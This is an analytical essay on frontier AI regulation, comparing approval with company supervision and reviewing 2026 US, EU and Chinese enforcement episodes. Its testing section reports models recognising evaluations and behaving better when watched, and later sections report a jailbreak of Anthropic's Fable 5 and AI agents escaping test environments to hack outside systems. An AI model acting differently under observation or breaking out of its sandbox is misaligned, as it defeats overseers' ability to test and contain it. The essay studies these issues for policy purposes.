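### Choosing which companies to cover

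Proposals differ on which companies to supervise. Wills suggests starting with those that develop the most capable systems, as judged by computing power or some other technical measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, exceeded a set amount.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year and trains ten powerful models, each just below the computing threshold. A law based on models would cover none of them, while a law based on spending would cover everything the company does, including its internal work and its protection of valuable research secrets. Neither law would cover a company that spends $50 million and retrains another developer's published model to design viruses. Spending is therefore a better way to find the leading developers than to find every dangerous model.

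Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and the government understand the risks before clearly dangerous models appear. Supervision suits that purpose better than approval does, because an agency that only judges finished models learns little about how a company works between releases. But they leave open which duties the law should impose, so a legislature could use their spending test to decide either which companies need approval for their models or which must accept supervisors.

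They also warn that US states might count training compute differently, so a law might cover a model in one state but not in another. Companies already track their spending, which should make a spending threshold easier to apply. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to add up subsidiaries' spending and whether research on chips counts as AI research.

### The dangers Wills concedes

Wills responds to the danger of capture by arguing that governments can attract talented people by offering them public service and real authority. This may help with recruitment, but people who join for good reasons can still become deferential when they talk to the company's staff every week and rely on them for explanations. An agency could move supervisors between companies to prevent this, but if it takes a year to learn how a developer works, a supervisor who moves every three years will spend a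 third of the time as a beginner.

Supervisors may also use their power arbitrarily or too eagerly. Wills acknowledges the tension with the rule of law, and relies on good institutional design and careful hiring to control it. He sees an advantage in letting companies that cooperate expect lighter oversight. But a company may then be afraid to challenge an unreasonable demand, because the supervisor could respond with more inspections. Courts would have trouble helping, since a hint or a request to wait leaves no formal order to review. A legislature could require written reasons for any delay longer than, say, two weeks. Courts could then examine those reasons, though the requirement would add paperwork.

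Wills addresses the danger that supervision will expand in scope by limiting it to the most capable developers and the gravest risks. A statute could list those risks, which would make it harder for officials to use a vague safety duty against AI tutors, as Ball imagines them doing. But the list could also prevent officials from acting on a danger that nobody had foreseen. Congress could reduce this problem by letting supervisors investigate any severe risk but requiring them to get further authority before acting on one that isn't listed.

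Leaks are a serious danger because one agency would hold secrets from several developers, making it a better target for spies than any single developer. Wills calls for strong security. Officials could also read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and never take copies of a model's weights. An approval agency with full access to models, as Salvador proposes, would need the same precautions. Wills's answers are fairly convincing on scope and leaks, but weaker on capture and arbitrary use, where much depends on who does the supervising.

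### What tests can show

A test can prove danger more easily than safety. If evaluators get a model to give working instructions for a weapon, they have shown that it is dangerous. If they can't, the model may be safe, or they may not have asked in the right way. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If a model gives dangerous help once in every million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. But if the public sends 100 million requests a day, the model will give dangerous help about 100 times daily.

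Models can also recognize tests. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell treated this mainly as something advanced models might do. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) then asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

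Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence in 2025 that models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take hidden actions against its instructions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and models were less likely to take hidden actions when they identified a situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory. Officials can make their tests more realistic, for example by using records of real work, but they can't be sure that a model won't recognize them as tests.

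Standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, become less useful as models improve. Salvador reports that the best model before 2020 answered 32 percent of the questions in a widely used general-knowledge test, where guessing would score 25 percent. By 2024 the best score was 90 percent, about the same as human experts. Once several models have nearly perfect scores, officials can't use the benchmark to tell which is more capable. Developers also lose a safety argument when their models pass tests of dangerous skills. They can no longer argue that the models are too weak to do much harm, so they have to show that their safeguards will hold against determined users, which is much harder to test.

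Between those two stages, nobody may know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or similar weapon, though it hadn't established that the model would. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Companies can choose to be careful when they are unsure, but an official needs legal grounds to act. Whether doubt is enough depends on who has the burden of proof.

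Nobody can calculate how many people a new AI model will harm in the way engineers can estimate casualties from a rocket launch. According to Salvador, the FAA's rules for commercial space launches limit expected casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001 per launch. Engineers can estimate a launch's expected casualties from the rocket's path, its reliability and the number of people below.

### When the tests are weak

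Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and the government is willing to release a model if the chance that it is dangerous is below 0.5 percent. A test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. Among models that pass, only about 0.2 percent are dangerous, so officials can rely on the result. Now suppose half of the dangerous models that the test used to catch recognize it and behave well. The test then catches only 45 percent, and about 1.2 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. (All these figures are invented.)

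In the second case, no test result would justify a release. An approval agency could refuse every model, but the developers, their customers and probably the president would soon object. Officials would then need another reason to approve models, and the easiest to defend is that the application is complete. They can check that the developer ran every required test, filled in every section and answered every question. The agency would look strict and might take months over each model, while doing little to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Its approval could even make matters worse by leading hospitals and power companies to trust a model they would otherwise have checked themselves.

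A supervisor can look for better evidence. Suppose internal records would reveal a problem in 80 percent of the dangerous models that pass the weak test, and would raise a false alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones. If the records of a model that passed look clean, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 1.2 percent to about 0.3 percent, which is low enough for a release. But this works only if the supervisor sees all the relevant records. If the company hands over only the clean ones, the supervisor learns nothing and the risk stays at 1.2 percent.

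A developer produces far more messages, code and test results than officials can read, so even an honest company has to choose what to show them. Supervisors therefore start with the company's summaries and ask its staff what matters. They also tend to examine whether the company has a sensible process for managing risk, because they can judge that more easily than the risk itself. A firm that looks well run can escape attention, as Northern Rock did. Approvers who lack good measurements tend to fall back on checking documents, while supervisors tend to trust the company's account. Officials can counter both tendencies by choosing some records at random and speaking to engineers without their managers present.

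| | Approval before release | Supervision of the company |
|---|---|---|
| **False approvals** | Uncommon if the tests are good, but likely if a dangerous model can pass them | Likely if officials trust the company too much or act too late, though they may notice dangers that tests miss |
| **False refusals** | Common when officials are unsure, because the developer has to wait | Less common, because the developer can go ahead unless officials act |
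| **Speed** | Slower for each new model and major update | Faster for ordinary releases, but officials may be slow to stop a dangerous one |
| **Review by courts** | Easier, because a refusal is a formal decision with a written record | Harder, because much of the pressure is informal |
| **Expertise** | Officials learn to design tests and compare models | Officials learn how each company works, but may adopt its outlook |

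Supervising each company is expensive because officials need years of close attention to learn what a summary leaves out. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Similar teams for five leading AI developers would need 75 to 100 people. At $200,000 per person, they would cost $15–20 million a year, which is more than the US center's budget but very little compared with what the developers spend. Such close supervision would be impractical in a much larger industry, which would also strain an approval agency.

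A legislature could use both approaches and require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the same day if supervisors discover a danger, but it can't recall copies of the weights once it has published them. If developers needed permission to publish the weights of the most capable models, regulators would still wrongly refuse some of them, given how weak the tests are. Those mistakes would do less harm than banning release altogether, because the developer could keep selling access to the model while officials learned more about it.

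## What happened when the US government used discretion over frontier models in 2026?

In 2026 US officials had no statutory power to approve frontier models or supervise their developers. They still used export law to get Anthropic to shut down its newest models, and OpenAI postponed a general release at their request. The Pentagon also used a purchasing law to exclude Anthropic from military work, and Anthropic fought that decision in court.

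### What Executive Order 14409 allowed

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified cyber benchmark, which the director of the National Security Agency applies to AI models. A model that scores above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark does not test biological capabilities, so a model that could design viruses but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

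The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government its 30 days of early access, and help officials choose the trusted partners who receive the model next.

The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. Officials therefore gained no licensing power from the order, but they could still stop a model if they found authority to do so in another law.

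### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline for finishing the benchmark. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a *jailbreak*.

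Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, said Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

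The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the legal basis for the directive in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence, if a product might otherwise reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

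Neither power fit the case well. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over technology or source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown also points to a pending bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, but the advisory opinions are stronger evidence. The regulation also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country.

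Export law also led officials to restrict access by nationality, which was an odd criterion. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access.

### The evidence and what Anthropic disputed

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested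 could write the same exploit code.

If those tests were sound, the directive removed little immediate danger, because the other models stayed on the market. But officials could still have had good reason to worry. By Anthropic's account, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. If outsiders find a gap within days of such testing, they may soon find a more serious one. Anthropic replied that no one had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that stopping a model over every narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases.

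In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the directive rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing center. He said no other department had reviewed the letter because the law did not require it.

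### How the dispute ended

Objections came quickly. On 18 June, House members questioned the new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew exactly who would be using it. Four days later Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

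Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurements, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. The company also promised the government more early access, staff to work alongside its evaluators and computing power for its research.

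Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The approval came four weeks after the president signed an order disclaiming any preclearance requirement.

Several important facts in this account rest on one side's word:

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
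| The first letter did not explain the security concern | Anthropic, and Bloomberg from a copy of the letter |
| The government offered only verbal evidence at first | Anthropic |
| Less capable models could do what Fable 5 did | Anthropic, from its own tests |
| Government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing the testers' view |
| The directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks | Kessler |
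| Officials feared that a group linked to China would exploit the jailbreak | Anonymous sources, according to The Next Web |

If the testers did think the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, either Lutnick overrode his department's experts or they reached that view only after he acted. Publishing the center's assessment, with the technical details removed, would settle the matter.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

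OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to the government before launch. On 26 June it announced that it was releasing them only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Sobhan (2026) also reported that officials had asked for the restriction, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI released the models more widely in July.

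*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an analysis of both episodes, calls the preview "government-mandated", whereas OpenAI said the government had requested it. OpenAI also said the "short-term step" was the best route to wider availability while it and the government worked out a process for future releases. But two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, a developer could hardly treat a request as optional.

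### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute with the Pentagon began because Anthropic wanted to keep limits on how the military used its Claude models. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 27 February 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

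Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation under the statute that covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She ruled that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that description. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

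On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intent, and rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

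The two rulings are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the California injunction does not lift the designation the appeals court upheld, so contractors must still comply with it. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision.

As a customer, the Pentagon was free to refuse a product that wouldn't do what it wanted. But the appeals court's reading also lets officials penalize a developer for building a restriction into its model. In February one department pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions, and in June another pressed it to strengthen them. In the delegation model's terms, officials' bias may differ between departments in direction as well as size.

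### Going to court and negotiating

The court cases took more than six months from the formal designation to the appeals ruling, whereas Anthropic negotiated its way out of the export directive in 18 days. In an invented example, a suspended model would earn 10 units a week. A company that settles after three weeks, with concessions costing 20, loses 50. If it sues and wins after 25 weeks, it loses 250, before paying its lawyers. Unless a judge suspends the order early, even a company certain to win would lose less by settling.

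The litigation produced information that the private export talks did not. Judges had to say what each statute meant and whether the evidence supported the decision. The government had to defend its claims, and according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer it abandoned the argument that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. In the export dispute, Lutnick withdrew the directive before Anthropic tested his reading of export law in court, so officials could try to use that reading again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

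Negotiation still had advantages for safety. Engineers from the company and the government could work on the flaw together, whereas a court can cancel an order but can't design a better classifier. Going to court also carries a risk for the whole industry, because the appeals court interpreted the supply-chain law as giving the government broader power than many lawyers had expected.

### Whether informal vetting is worse than licensing

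Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had created a licensing system in disguise, which might be worse than a formal one. He also dislikes drug-style approval, but says a formal regulator has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow an appeal, within limits set by Congress. In the summer of 2026, nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what had made it safe enough to sell again.

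His argument about predictability is strong. He is less convincing when he says the episode showed that companies refusing the voluntary tests would probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it had worked with government testers for weeks before the launch. If so, cooperation did not protect it. That makes the system even harder to predict, but it doesn't fit a simple account of punishment for refusing. A formal regime could also have been worse for developers, since Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days and an approval agency might have held it back for months.

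The best defence of the government is that it had to act on new information. Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak after Fable 5 had passed through extensive testing, so even a careful approval process might have missed it. A regulation would have taken months to write, and attackers could have copied the technique in that time. Officials also had reason to keep the details secret, since publishing them would have taught others how to repeat the attack. They then loosened the restrictions in stages as the safeguards improved. Mayer Brown is doubtful about the legal theory but accepts that public evidence of the models' offensive capabilities gave the government's concern a factual basis.

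This justifies the order's speed better than its form. Anthropic had to repair the flaw, so not giving it a written explanation could only slow the repair. The need for speed also can't explain why the public still had no technical account after the danger had passed. Members of Congress objected to this part of the episode. S&P Global reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the use of private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

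### What the events reveal about officials' incentives

Theories of time inconsistency predict that officials will hesitate to block a finished and valuable model. Lutnick blocked Anthropic's three days after its release, despite serious harm to its customers, which makes later threats more believable. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits the idea that blocking one developer also influences others. But OpenAI was already discussing the June order with the administration and might have limited the launch anyway.

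Fear of blame could explain both the directive and its withdrawal. After Amazon's report reached the government, officials who ignored it could easily have been blamed for an attack using the same technique. As the shutdown continued, complaints from customers and Congress also made it riskier for officials to keep the models offline. But officials who cared only about preventing cyberattacks might have acted at the same times, issuing the directive after the warning and withdrawing it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Only internal messages or sworn testimony could show which motive mattered more.

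The two cases more clearly support the idea that officials document their reasons when they expect to have to justify them. Hegseth's formal determination contained findings he could defend in court, although he had announced the outcome on social media four days earlier. Lutnick's first letter gave Anthropic no comparable explanation. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the statutes had different requirements, but the contrast fits the theory that judicial review makes officials do more visible work without necessarily changing their decisions.

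Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is the best evidence of a political motive, because she reached it after examining the government's reasons. But it concerns the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so it doesn't show why Lutnick acted in June. The appeals court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims about the parallel designation.

Nobody outside the government can calculate how often officials made the right decision. The public knows about one directive and one request, but not how many models officials examined and left alone. If they let a dangerous model through, it may not have caused visible harm yet. There was no known attack during the 18 days, but that doesn't show that the shutdown prevented one.

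### The White House accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight that each company should have under the accord: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

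The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. A company can therefore choose both its auditor and the tests, and the accord gives officials no way to penalize a weak choice. An outside auditor may still find problems that staff missed, and a board committee that receives a bad report can't easily claim ignorance later.

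On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement gave the Force no power to license, test or halt a model. The Force will study how agencies could respond better to AI incidents under their existing authority, and its report is due at the start of February 2027.

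The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force coordinates the department's AI cases, recommends enforcement priorities and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges. This makes enforcement easier to direct centrally, but doesn't make any new conduct illegal.

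The accord and the new bodies left in place the powers that officials had used earlier in the year. At the end of 2026, a developer planning a release still had to consider whether the Commerce Secretary might send it a letter, and had no published standard for predicting when he would.

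## How much do existing AI laws leave to the regulator's judgement?

The European Union, China, California and New York have written requirements for AI developers into law, whereas US federal officials used powers under export and purchasing law in 2026. If a developer were about to release a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer networks, EU officials could dispute whether its safeguards were good enough. Californian officials could mostly just check whether the developer had kept its published promises. China would require the model to pass numerical tests before launch, but those tests mainly cover what it says about politics and other sensitive subjects.

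### One European duty, from the statute to a fine

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as risk that is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to test these models and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but it doesn't state how much risk is too much.

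Even the choice of which models to cover depends on both a rule and the regulator's discretion. The rule is a threshold of 10^25 operations, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission can also designate models below it, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of the detail by turning a broad principle into more specific steps. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety chapter as independent experts appointed by the Commission. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *From Principles to Rules*. A developer that signs the code has to write a safety framework and review it at least every 12 months. It also has to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The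 EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

The developer chooses how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer must make this choice in advance, using measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. In a hypothetical case, a developer decides not to release any model that breaks into a test network in more than 20 percent of attempts. It can release a model that scores 15 percent if the other systemic risks are also acceptable. If the model scores 25 percent, the developer can't simply raise the limit to 30 percent and release it. But the developer chose the 20 percent limit, built the test network and decided when to stop testing.

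*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office therefore enforces the law against definitions it has little power over. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose such choices without telling them what to choose. This would help officials compare developers, because a 20 percent limit on an easy test network may be stricter than a 10 percent limit on a hard one.

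The AI Office can still object to the limit itself. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, so signing it doesn't replace the duty in the statute. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither the code nor a European technical standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta avoids the code's procedures but knows less about what officials will accept.

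If European Commission officials doubt a developer's assessment, they can demand documents, evaluate the model themselves if those are insufficient, and then request changes. The Commission's *Article 93* page shows that it may require measures to reduce a risk when its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The next line, which lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, doesn't repeat that condition. Officials need only consider the step "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure.

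The Commission can fine a developer that ignores these requests or refuses access for an evaluation (Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer. It must also take account of commitments made under the code (the European Commission's *Article 101* page), which gives developers another reason to sign it.

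If the developer went to the EU courts, judges would normally look only for a clear error in the office's view of the 20 percent limit, but they could change the amount of a fine. Article 93 also lets the office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests anything. If the developer agrees to delay its model during those talks, there may be no decision to challenge in court.

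### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it first used them to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety, including tests by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

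The office already had a difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before the news became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But Virkkunen told journalists in November that the office had learned of some incidents from the press and that developers themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

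On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the replies arrived on 24 November.

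In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not publicly restricted a model or fined a developer under these powers.

The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes at that stage. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The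 developers can reply that this duty applies only once a model is on the market. That argument is weaker for any escaped model already on sale, and the EU courts may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

The office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying a Politico report, counted 37 officials in the safety unit and said it had struggled to recruit. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

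If the 38 safety officials divided their time equally between ten leading developers, each developer would get fewer than four officials, while the Federal Reserve has 15 to 20 for each of the largest American banks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. According to an open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them. By September the Commission had begun to build that capacity by creating secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

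Officials also have reasons to keep asking questions instead of making a decision. A request for information takes little effort and shows that the office is active. A court could overturn an order to restrict a model, as happened with the Intel fine, and the order would provoke the US government. Soares reported that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". But officials who had already questioned a developer would look negligent if its agents then attacked a European hospital. Fear of that blame could explain the planned proceedings, but so could a belief that the companies broke the law.

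### China's numerical tests

The security assessment and filing under China's interim measures of 2023 work as approval regulation, because a company can't open its service to the public until officials accept the filing. The company applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which reviews the documents and tests the service before the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing does its own review. An app that merely uses another company's approved model usually needs only a local registration.

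The measures state the aims broadly. For example, services must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination. A technical document issued in early 2024, known as TC260-003, made the assessment far more precise, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over its approach from November 2025. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to breaches of trade secrets. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The 2024 document set these pass marks:

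| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making the model refuse everything that mentions politics. But the precise pass marks leave other gaps. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time, just below the required 90, still has about a 17 percent chance of passing because the sample is random. If the company draws three separate samples and submits the best result, the chance rises to about 42 percent. The company also writes its own questions, so it can meet the required number in each category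 with easy ones.

None of these tests measures how well a model can break into a network or help design a virus, so the model in the opening example could pass them all. China's tests are therefore better evidence of how precise rules work than of how to control the severe risks that concern EU and US officials.

### How officials and companies use the Chinese tests

Officials keep a great deal of discretion despite the numbers in the written standard. They ask the model their own questions, which the company doesn't know in advance. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first review without a clear explanation. Its staff asked other companies what to change, and it passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

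Officials can also delay a decision for reasons outside the standard. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had held up AI features that Apple was developing with Alibaba. The newspaper's sources blamed the trade dispute with the United States.

The system has still approved many services. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August after receiving approval. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 apps or features. The reviews did not stop the industry from growing, but these figures don't measure how strict the reviews were, because the regulator publishes approvals but not refusals, withdrawn applications or waiting times.

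Some evidence suggests that companies prepare for the test itself. A developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models had to answer certain questions during the review, but that nobody was watching once they went live. Some companies then blocked every question about President Xi Jinping. In this case gaming the test made the public service more restrictive, because the companies feared a politically embarrassing answer more than a complaint about an unhelpful one. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that specialist agencies had emerged to coach companies through the process.

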